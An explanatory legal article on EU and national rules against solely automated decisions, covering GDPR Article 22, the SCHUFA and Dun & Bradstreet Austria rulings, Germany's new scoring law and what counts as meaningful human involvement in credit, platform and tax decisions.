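# Laws that forbid fully automated decisions, and what counts as meaningful human oversight

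## What is a ban on fully automated decisions?

A ban on fully automated decisions is a legal rule that stops an organisation from letting software alone make an important decision about a person, such as a dismissal, a loan or a welfare benefit. France wrote such a rule into law in 1978, a 1995 directive required EU member states to adopt one, and the United Kingdom and several US states now have their own versions. Some of these rules require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person can be reached afterwards.

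The ride-hailing company Uber is a recent example. Between 2018 and 2022, its software monitored European drivers' accounts, and Uber closed an account when the software flagged possible fraud or the driver's customer rating fell below a threshold. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), a first flag led to a temporary closure, and persistently low ratings led to a permanent one. Drivers cannot earn money on the platform while their accounts are closed. The Dutch data protection authority investigated with its French counterpart, the CNIL, and found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these closures, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. Uber maintains that a person was always involved in permanent closures and has said it will appeal.

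### Calculating, supporting and deciding

Software can play three different roles when a company decides whether to close a driver's account. It can calculate the driver's average rating. It can list the drivers with the lowest averages for an employee, who reviews each file and decides, which lawyers call decision support. Or it can close the account itself. Bans on automated decisions target this third role and don't prohibit the calculation.

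The laws also do not cover trivial decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the spam filter as an example of full automation. It decides which messages reach an inbox, and the laws do not require a person to check those decisions. They apply to significant decisions, meaning those with legal effects on a person or similarly serious effects, such as loss of income or refusal of credit. Many of these decisions involve profiling, the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or creditworthiness from personal data.

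The line between supporting a decision and making it is not always clear. Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of partial automation is a bank employee who decides on a loan after a system has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. The employee may simply follow the score, either because computers seem rational and infallible or because doing so reduces her own responsibility. The tendency to follow a machine's output even against other evidence is called automation bias.

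Most of these laws depend on the word "solely". In *Minding the machine*, a study of the EU's first rule on the subject, Bygrave (2000) pointed out that on a very strict reading no decision is ever solely automated, because people write the programs, so the rule would never apply. He proposed instead that a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises any real influence on its outcome, even if someone signs it. For example, an employee who closes every account on a list without opening a file has no real influence on those decisions. From here on, a solely automated decision means one made without meaningful human involvement, and meaningful human involvement means a person's real influence on the decision before it takes effect.

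### Four legal forms

Laws bring a person into the decision process in four main ways. Most of the examples come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and its AI Act of 2024, which governs AI systems as products.

| Legal form | What it requires | Example | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sole-reliance ban | A given decision must rest on more than an automated output | Under the GDPR, a bank may not refuse a loan on a computed score alone, some exceptions aside | Scores and flags that a person really weighs; full automation within the exceptions |
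| Human-decision rule | A human being must take a given decision | Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human being must decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account | Automated monitoring, flagging and recommending, up to the decision itself |
| Human review on request | A person must reconsider an automated decision if the affected person asks | An applicant whom software has refused credit online can have an employee look at the case again | Automated decisions that take effect at once, and stand if nobody asks |
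| Duty of human oversight | People must be able to monitor, understand, override and stop a system | Under the AI Act, an employer using high-risk recruitment software must assign competent people to oversee it | Individual outputs that no person has examined |

These rules would affect the Uber driver differently. A sole-reliance ban makes closing his account unlawful unless an exception applies or a person has seriously considered the case. A human-decision rule also requires a person to decide before the account closes. With human review on request, the account closes first, and the driver goes without income until he complains and somebody responds. A duty of oversight requires the company to have staff who would notice if the fraud model was making errors and could switch it off. This protects the driver only indirectly, and he may never deal with those staff.

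A sole-reliance ban restricts what a decision can be based on, while a human-decision rule restricts who can take it, so a decision can satisfy the second but not the first. An employee who clicks "confirm" on each closure the software proposes has literally taken the decision, even though it is based only on the software's output. The strictness of a human-decision rule therefore depends on how courts interpret the word "take".

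Legislators often combine the forms. The GDPR, for example, has a sole-reliance ban with three exceptions, which the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) lists as contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. For decisions made under the contract or consent exception, it adds human review on request as a safeguard.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule is older than most of the systems it now governs. Early data protection laws, such as that of the German state of Hesse, did not cover automated decisions. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the idea to France, where the press revealed a government project called SAFARI that would have linked the state's files on its citizens through a single identifier. The scandal eventually led to a general law on computing and civil liberties. The government's 1976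 draft restricted automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the restriction to private organisations.

Under Article 2 of the final text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), no court decision involving a judgement of human behaviour may have as its basis (*pour fondement*) an automated processing of information that defines the person's profile or personality. An administrative or private decision involving such a judgement may not have that processing as its only basis (*pour seul fondement*). The word "only" meant that an official or an employer could use a computed profile as long as something else counted too, whereas a judge could not base a ruling on one at all.

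Djeffal reads the rule for judges as outlawing even decision support. That may go slightly further than the text, since a judge who saw a profile but ruled on other grounds would seem to comply. The stricter treatment of courts has lasted. Forty years later, a committee of the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), a change to a data protection bill that kept the same split between court decisions and all others.

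Article 3 of the 1978 law also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relies on the results against them. Later laws took up this right.

Few countries copied any of this. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, had no such rule, and Bygrave lists only Portugal and Spain, in the early 1990s, as other early adopters. The rule spread through EU legislation. In 1990 the European Commission proposed a right not to be subject to decisions based only on an automated profile, with no exceptions, and the European Parliament added some. Djeffal reports that in the EU's Council, where the member governments sit, it was controversial even to include a rule.

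The outcome was Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects, such as work performance or creditworthiness. There were exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, mostly on condition of safeguards. Directives work through national laws, so the right varied by country. Belgium prohibited such decisions, while Norway, which follows much EU law without being a member, gave people a right they had to invoke themselves.

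Courts and regulators seldom applied Article 15 in the two decades or so that it was in force. Bygrave had anticipated this in 2000, when he compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any of four conditions was missing: there had to be a decision, with significant effects, taken solely by automated means, on the basis of an evaluation of the person's character. A cash machine that refused a customer because her account was empty fell outside the rule, since an account balance is not a judgement of character, but a refusal based on an automated analysis of her payment history fell inside it. In his reading, even a successful objection only required the organisation to review its criteria critically, after which it could keep them. Fully automated decisions of this kind were also still far from widespread at the time.

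The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and the rule is now in Article 22. The European Parliament's 2014 draft was stricter. It would have covered profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and would have required a human assessment with an explanation. The final compromise kept only "solely", so the rule does not cover decision support, even when a person relies on it heavily, as long as she has real influence on the decision. Article 22 also added express rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged Article 22 stronger than its predecessor on its face, but doubted that it would have much practical effect on automated profiling.

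### The reasons legislators give

The justifications for these bans have changed less than the technology. In 1977, after reading about "crime coefficients" in the United States, French senators worried that decisions would lose their "humane character". Bygrave finds the same argument from dignity behind the 1995 directive, as a concern that a person's data record would come to count for more than the person. He thought that being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, be a significant harm in itself.

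The other main concern in the senators' report was a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The Commission repeated this concern in 1992, writing that the output of sophisticated software looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

Discretion matters most in unusual cases. The senators were especially uneasy about computers making decisions that require someone to interpret the law. Bygrave describes a loan program that ignores certain details of an applicant's life and so underestimates what she could borrow. The Commission suggested that when a credit score was bad, the final answer should be held back until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

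People should also have a chance to be heard. The Commission argued in 1990 that an institution that bases a decision on someone's "data shadow" takes away that person's ability to influence the outcome. The Council of Europe's revised treaty, Convention 108+, makes this the core of the right, under which nobody should be subject to a significant, solely automated decision without having their views taken into consideration.

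Machines also make mistakes, often because their data give an incomplete or misleading picture of the person. The senators conceded that human decisions can be wrong too.

### Whom the GDPR and the AI Act bind

The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU member state. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's summary, data protection law gives rights to people whose data others use and imposes duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use the data. A bank is the controller for its loan applications even if it bought its scoring software from someone else. Controllers outside the EU must also comply when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

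The AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, binds a different set of actors. Providers develop AI systems and place them on the market, and deployers use them professionally. The heaviest duties short of outright prohibition apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruitment, managing workers and credit scoring. One of these duties is human oversight, which providers must design for and deployers must assign people to carry out. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, compared the GDPR with a draft of the Act. They called human intervention no panacea, but wanted the law to integrate it better into the oversight of such systems.

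A platform that builds its own fraud model and uses it on its drivers is at once the controller of their data and the provider and deployer of the system. The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, so a fixed rule written by an engineer, such as closing every account below a set rating, may fall outside it. The GDPR still applies to that rule, because a decision about a person triggers Article 22 however simple the program that makes it.

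## What does Article 22 of the GDPR forbid?

Article 22 forbids organisations from making significant decisions about people solely by automated means, with three exceptions. The article words this as a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions its nickname, the "Kafka provision".

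An online loan refusal shows how the parts of the article work together. Suppose Anna applies for a €5,000 loan on her bank's website. Software compares her income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers and refuses her within seconds. No employee sees the application.

### The conditions of the ban

In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court (CJEU, 2023) held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

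The GDPR does not define "decision". The judges read the word broadly, relying on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles. The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Anna's refusal clearly counts. A statistic about a group is not a decision, and data protection law does not cover it until somebody applies it to an individual, because it concerns no identifiable person. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a predictive model in which 80% of the people in one postcode pay their bills late. Scores and recommendations are harder to classify. The CJEU treated a credit score as a decision in itself where lenders draw strongly on it, and Davis and Schwemer, in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that recommendations leading to a particular outcome should count too.

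Anna's refusal also rests solely on automated processing, because nobody looked at her file. Article 22 would not apply if a loan officer with the authority to approve the loan had weighed the software's recommendation against her new employment contract, even if he had still refused her. It would apply if he passed on every recommendation without reading it.

It is less clear whether the software must also evaluate the person. The 1995 directive required this, so it did not cover a cash machine that refused a customer with an empty account. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it covers other kinds of processing too, but Recital 71 still describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, note that scholars disagree on the point. The disagreement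 does not affect Anna's case, because predicting whether she will repay is profiling. If Article 22 does not require an evaluation, though, the cash machine's refusal falls outside it only because the effect on the customer is small.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a contract, denying housing benefit or refusing entry to a country. Anna had no legal right to the loan, so her refusal has to qualify as similarly significant. It does, because the EU's data protection authorities include decisions about access to credit, health care, jobs and university places in this group. They consider an online fashion advert shown to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region too minor to qualify. But advertising may qualify if a lender keeps showing adverts for high-interest loans to people it knows are in financial difficulty.

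The decision's effect can be good or bad. The EU's separate data protection directive for police and criminal justice authorities refers to "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 does not use that word. So, on its face, Article 22 also covers a loan approved by software alone, since the approval leads to a contract.

### The three exceptions and their safeguards

Anna's bank may still leave the decision to software if one of three exceptions applies.

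| Exception | What Anna's bank would need | Who provides the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract | Proof that no effective but less intrusive method would do | The bank |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | A law that permits automated credit decisions and contains suitable safeguards | The legislature, in the law itself |
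| The person has given explicit consent | Anna's free and express agreement to an automated decision | The bank |

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must at least let Anna obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She could phone the bank, explain that the missed payment on her record was a disputed bill, and ask an employee to reconsider. According to the regulators, the employee must have the authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including what Anna adds.

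Article 22 does not list these rights for decisions that a law authorises. It requires only that the law contain "suitable measures". In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that such a law must give people at least the same rights to human intervention, to a hearing and to a challenge. The law must also oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. The court took these requirements from recital 71, although Thouvenin and colleagues point out that recitals are not legally binding in themselves. Human review on request is therefore now a minimum under all three exceptions.

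Regulators interpret "necessary" strictly. An organisation must show that no other effective method would reach the same goal with less intrusion on privacy, so lower cost alone should not be enough. Regulators accept that an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. They were more doubtful about credit checks. *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy on the regulators' 2017 draft, reports that a credit check before a contract would not always qualify. An online lender with thousands of applications a day therefore has an arguable case, while a small bank with loan officers has a weak one. The CJEU did not need to interpret "necessary" in *SCHUFA*, and the European Commission has since proposed to relax the requirement.

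For consent to be valid, Anna must agree explicitly to an automated decision, so accepting the bank's general terms is not enough. She must also know beforehand what she is agreeing to, and agree freely. A bank that offers no other way to apply will struggle to show that she agreed freely.

The CJEU stressed that even under an exception, the processing must comply with the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy, and have one of the ordinary legal grounds that every use of personal data needs. National legislatures cannot waive these requirements when they authorise automated decisions, or fix in advance the result of a balancing of interests that EU law requires case by case. Regulators add that an organisation cannot rely on its own "legitimate interests", a ground that permits much other profiling, instead of one of the three exceptions.

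The rule is stricter for what the GDPR calls special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Even where an exception applies, a solely automated decision may not be based on these data unless the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases the controller needs suitable safeguards. If Anna's bank used her health records, it could not rely on contractual necessity alone. Regulators treat inferred data in the same way, so the same limit would apply if the bank used a model to infer from her card payments that she was ill.

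Recital 71 also states that such decisions should not concern children, but Article 22 does not mention children. Regulators therefore do not treat the recital as an absolute ban. They advise organisations that they should generally not rely on the Article 22 exceptions to make such decisions about children, but allow for cases such as protecting a child's welfare.

### A right to invoke or a prohibition

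For more than five years after the GDPR took effect, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers when none of the exceptions applies, or only gives people a right to object to them. If it only gives Anna a right, the bank may let software refuse applicants until one of them objects, and breaks the law only if it then fails to decide that person's case without the software. If it is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law with its first automated refusal, whether or not the applicant knows that software made it, and a regulator can fine the bank without waiting for an objection.

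In its draft guidelines of October 2017, the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), the body through which national data protection authorities then coordinated their work, read Article 22 as a prohibition. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, wrote that this did not seem to match the GDPR's text. Critics in *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had understood the article as a right to opt out. In the European Banking Federation's *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017), banks, which had an obvious interest in the answer, asked the regulators to return to the wording of the GDPR and argued that automated decisions can be fairer than human ones, which are often biased. The WP29 kept its reading in the final guidelines of February 2018.

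Most scholars agreed with the regulators that Article 22 is a prohibition. By 2022 an Austrian court and two Dutch courts had also called it one, though none explained why. Thouvenin and colleagues defended the minority view and set out the arguments on both sides.

They first pointed out that the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions all use the word "right", and that the article is in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", which would be odd if Article 22(1) banned those decisions. They also argued that a right respects human dignity better than a ban, because people can choose whether a person or a machine decides. They accepted that this works only if Anna learns in time that software will decide her case.

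They gave most weight to the draft AI Act, which would permit most AI systems under certain conditions. They thought a general ban on automated decisions could hardly be reconciled with it. This argument is weaker than the ones based on the wording, because a 2021 proposal is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2016, and one law can allow a product while another restricts a particular use of it.

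The best argument for reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition is the consent exception, and Thouvenin and colleagues themselves called it powerful. If Anna only had a right to object, she could accept an automated decision by staying silent, so an exception for explicit consent would have no purpose. The WP29 made a similar argument about human intervention. Anyone who objected under Article 22(1) would in effect be asking for a person to step in, so objecting would always bypass the contract and consent exceptions and make them meaningless. Thouvenin and colleagues' reading avoids this problem because the right to object would apply only where no exception exists, and the right to human intervention only where one does.

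Both sides also cited the police directive, which expressly prohibits solely automated decisions unless a law with appropriate safeguards authorises them. Those who read Article 22 as a prohibition wanted to interpret the two laws consistently, while their opponents argued that the directive showed legislators could write an express prohibition when they wanted one. Thouvenin and colleagues blamed the dispute on poor drafting and thought the EU's legislators should have settled it themselves.

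The CJEU ended the dispute in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that Article 22(1) "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that a breach does not depend on anyone invoking the right. In its brief reasoning, the Court adopted the view of the Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, and read the exceptions together with recital 71 as the only cases in which a solely automated decision is allowed. It did not address the objection about the duty to inform, but the objection can be answered, because the duty still serves a purpose whenever an exception makes the decision lawful. The bank therefore acted unlawfully the moment its software refused Anna, unless it can show that an exception applied.

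### What the organisation must explain

Anna cannot usefully contest a refusal she does not understand. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR therefore require the bank to inform her without being asked. Article 13 applies to data she supplied, and Article 14 to data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency. Under both, the bank must tell her that it uses automated decision-making, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for her. Article 15 entitles her to the same information on request. The bank must also assess the risks in a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, as Zuiderveen Borgesius explains.

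Scholars long disagreed about whether these provisions entitled Anna to an explanation of her own refusal. Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that some scholars found a right to explanation in the GDPR, while others doubted such a right would be effective, partly because so many algorithmic decisions fall outside Article 22. The WP29 thought that Article 15 required general information, such as the factors used and their overall weight, rather than an explanation of a particular decision. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ goes further and lets people ask for the reasoning behind any data processing whose results an organisation applies to them, however small the effect.

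In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, decided the case on the basis that Article 22 applied, without discussing whether losing the contract affected her significantly enough for it to apply.

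CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. That score conflicted with the profiling behind the refusal, which had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK, and the decision became final. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough.

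CK challenged the city's decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. He listed the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all this.

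The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result in their case, which goes further than the WP29 had. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complicated. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency therefore had to explain how it had arrived at the rating it actually used, and why that rating differed from the score it had sent to CK.

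The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell Anna that its software would have approved the loan if her monthly debt repayments had been €150 lower. She could then check whether the bank had the right figure, and dispute the refusal if it did not.

The judges held that an organisation does not have to disclose trade secrets directly to the person who asks, but it cannot refuse simply by calling the information secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a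 trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This lets CK and Anna challenge a claim of secrecy, but they may have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation they received is true.

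## When is a score or a flag already the decision?

So far, Anna's bank has run its own software and no employee has seen her application. Many lenders work differently. Suppose the bank buys a credit score from an agency, and a loan officer reads the score and signs the refusal. The agency can argue that it only supplied a number, and the bank can argue that its officer made the decision, not software alone. If both are right, Article 22 covers neither company, even though Anna lost the loan because of a calculation that nobody checked. A similar problem arises within one organisation when software chooses which tax returns or job applications a person will look at.

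### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts consumers' behavior, such as whether they will repay a loan, for lenders and other clients. It places each consumer in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

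OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in 2018, without success, and then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision. The judges found the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, so the remaining question was whether the score significantly affected the person. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. A score with such a "determining role" affects the person significantly, so calculating it is itself a decision.

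Normally, the loan officer's behaviour is evidence of whether she had real influence on the refusal. If the score is itself the decision, she acts after it, and her behaviour is evidence of how much weight the score carries. SCHUFA could not avoid Article 22 merely by pointing out that its clients employ people. It would need to show that those people often lend despite a poor score.

The judges also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it under Article 15, because it would have taken no automated decision. The bank might owe OQ an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and the other act on it.

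SCHUFA may therefore calculate decisive scores only under one of the three exceptions. A credit agency is poorly placed to rely on contract or consent, because borrowers usually deal with the bank, so much depended on whether German law authorised the practice. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act gave that authorisation, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

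### Proving that a score was decisive

The CJEU set no threshold for "strongly". Within two weeks of the judgment, Hoffmann (2023) noted in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* that it left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it.

German courts have since disagreed about both. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, an overview of the case law, describes three regional courts that sided with consumers. The Leipzig court held that an abstract risk of the score being decisive was enough. The Bamberg court inferred that the score was decisive from its commercial use and from letters written by banks. It barred SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by purely automated means and awarded her €1,000. The Bayreuth court presumed that the score was decisive because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market,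 found that SCHUFA had not rebutted the presumption, and awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments.

The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required specific proof that the score determined the refusal in the claimant's own case. They point out that the law also requires banks to consider matters such as income and assets. In its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 08.09.2025* (2025), the Munich court likewise expected a claimant who wanted to stop an agency from using particular characteristics to set out which data the agency had actually used.

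The higher courts are right that the CJEU created no general presumption, because it relied on a finding of fact by the Wiesbaden court. But that finding concerned how banks usually treat low scores, not what happened in OQ's own application, so the CJEU had no proof about the individual refusal. Such proof is also hard to obtain. A claimant needs to know how the agency made her score and how the bank used it, but her clearest right to that information, under Article 15, depends on Article 22 applying.

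In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court eventually ruled that SCHUFA had not adequately explained OQ's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. A summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, adds that general information is not enough and that the commissioner must act against SCHUFA, though he may choose the means. The Bayreuth court had also ordered an explanation of which data influenced the score and with what weight. It held in LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) that trade secrecy did not prevent this, which is less cautious than the CJEU's procedure, where an authority or court weighs the secret first.

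### Does the test catch ordinary decision support?

Most organisations that use scores want their staff to take them seriously. If strong reliance on a score is enough to make it the decision, a bank that gives its loan officers an accurate score could find that it or its supplier has been breaking the law for years. The rule's history supports this worry, because the EU's legislators rejected the wording "solely or predominantly" and the CJEU's judgment can seem to bring "predominantly" back. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) argued that the judgment concerned only external scoring by credit agencies and opposed extending it.

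The Court applied "solely" to the score, which no person had influenced, so it did not loosen the word. If an officer really weighs the score, and sometimes lends despite a bad one, the score does not have a determining role, and Article 22 applies to neither her bank nor the agency.

Bitkom's narrower point is stronger. When the bank calculates the score itself, Anna can ask one company about both the score and the refusal, so there is no gap between two companies to close. If the officer merely signs, the refusal is already a solely automated decision under the ordinary test of real influence. But the Court reached its conclusion from the wording before it considered the gap, and its broad concept of a decision doesn't depend on how many companies are involved.

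Proving reliance is a bigger difficulty. An officer who studies every file independently may agree with a good score nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that she relies on it. Proof would require knowing what she would have decided without the score, or how she reacts when it is plainly wrong. The agency can't easily observe this, yet the lawfulness of its calculation depends on it. The same score may be a decision when an online shop offers payment by instalments and one factor among many when a bank considers a mortgage. The Bayreuth court drew a similar distinction between automated mass business and large loans. Some US statutes specify a degree of influence, with phrases such as "materially influences", but somebody still has to measure it.

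### Germany's new scoring rule

The German parliament avoided the question of what counts as decisive by using the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026) reports that parliament passed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act on 17 April 2026. The act takes effect on 20 November 2026, to give companies time to adapt. Unlike section 31, which it replaces, the new section covers both making and using scores. Contrary to what Bitkom wanted, it also covers a company's own scores when they predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract with that person.

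The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) sets out the conditions and the reasons for them. Companies may not build these scores from health data or other special categories of data, age, sex, names, social network data, movements on bank accounts, or addresses, and may not score minors. The old section banned the use of addresses only when a score rested exclusively on them, which the committee thought made the ban easy to avoid. The new section keeps the consent exception, and AfD members predicted in committee that borrowers would consent to the use of excluded data in return for better terms.

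Anyone can ask the company that made a score for the data and criteria behind it, the weight of the most influential ones, how reliable it is as a prediction, and who received it. As worded, this right does not depend on whether the score was decisive, so a claimant can get this evidence before she has to prove her case.

She also has the usual Article 22 safeguards against a decision based on the score. The committee estimated that about 20,000 people a year would contest a decision and that each case would take 15 minutes, including collecting the data and drafting a reply, which leaves little time to reconsider the decision. For consumer loans, the same act in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, goes beyond Article 22 by letting a borrower demand that a person step in whenever the credit check includes automated processing, even if an employee made the decision. The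 lender must explain the check, hear her and review its decision.

### Decisions made in several stages

*SCHUFA* involved two steps. Binns and Veale had already examined longer chains in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) and argued that Article 22 was hard to apply to them consistently. One of their concerns was triage, where software sends some cases to people and decides the rest itself. Suppose an insurer's software rejects one claim in ten and passes the others to staff, who examine them carefully. Although people are heavily involved in the process as a whole, no one reviews the claims the software rejects. Since Article 22 protects individuals, the insurer shouldn't be able to rely on the care it took with other people's claims.

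An early automated step can also settle the outcome before a person reviews anything. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the ranking is the decision for the other 950, because it determined their rejection. For the top 50, it may be ordinary decision support. The same ranking can therefore fall under Article 22 for some applicants but not others. If the recruiter also reads a few of the rejected applications, that changes the position only of those applicants.

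When several scores are combined, it is harder to tell where the decision is made. For example, one program might rate an applicant's CV, another a test, and a manager the interview, with a formula adding the three ratings. No single rating settles the outcome. If the interview makes up 10% of the total, the manager has taken part, but for most applicants no rating she could give would change the result. By Bygrave's standard of real influence, her involvement counts only where her rating could change the result.

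Binns and Veale also asked whether a decision must actually affect a person significantly, or whether it is enough that it could. The Dutch data protection authority, citing an Amsterdam appeal court, has since taken the view that it is enough if that kind of decision could affect people significantly. An organisation therefore cannot defend an automated process by pointing to people who benefited from it.

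### Selecting people for a check

*Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) treats almost any choice by a system as a decision if it has consequences for an individual. The Dutch data protection authority wrote the advice for the state secretary responsible for taxation, who had asked whether software that selects tax returns for checking needs new legislation. If software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% as low-risk.

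Because the concept of a decision is so broad, the limit has to come from the consequences. The authority does not normally consider it significant when someone must answer questions, wait longer, or face a higher chance of having an error discovered. It does consider it significant when software alone triggers an unannounced home visit, a risk flag passes automatically to other public bodies, or one flag leads to intrusive checks year after year.

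In the authority's analysis, meaningful human involvement comes between the automated decision and its consequences. The flag may be fully automated as long as an official examines the case before anything significant happens to the person. On that basis, the authority allows public bodies to select cases by risk without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it beforehand.
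- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The flag has consequences for the person only after meaningful human involvement.
- The flag has no other significant effects automatically, for example because the system stores or shares it.
- The person can find out about the selection, in principle no later than the final decision.

Under the third condition, an official must know how the selection rule works and check whether its assumption holds in the case at hand. Otherwise the decision is still solely automated. The authority also rules out selection criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights of a neural network, because the person affected could not challenge them effectively in court.

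The Dutch tax administration runs every income tax return through selection rules. One rule might select first-time home owners because they often make mistakes. An official checks the selected returns, and the authority considers this meaningful involvement if the official understands the rule. Software assesses the rest without human review, and a tax assessment has legal effects.

Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions of this kind only if they are not based on profiling, but profiling put these returns on the automatic track. The authority resolves this by separating two decisions. The decision not to select a return is based on profiling but has no significant effect. The assessment has legal effect, but its amount comes from the taxpayer's own figures and other known facts, and the risk profile does not change it. General administrative law provides sufficient safeguards, including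 the right to object.

This separation is convincing for a taxpayer who filled in her return correctly. But if she forgot a deduction, the low-risk profile means no official will notice and she pays too much. The authority partly addresses this problem elsewhere in the advice, where it expects automated systems to look for signs of mistakes that harm the citizen as well as those that harm the state.

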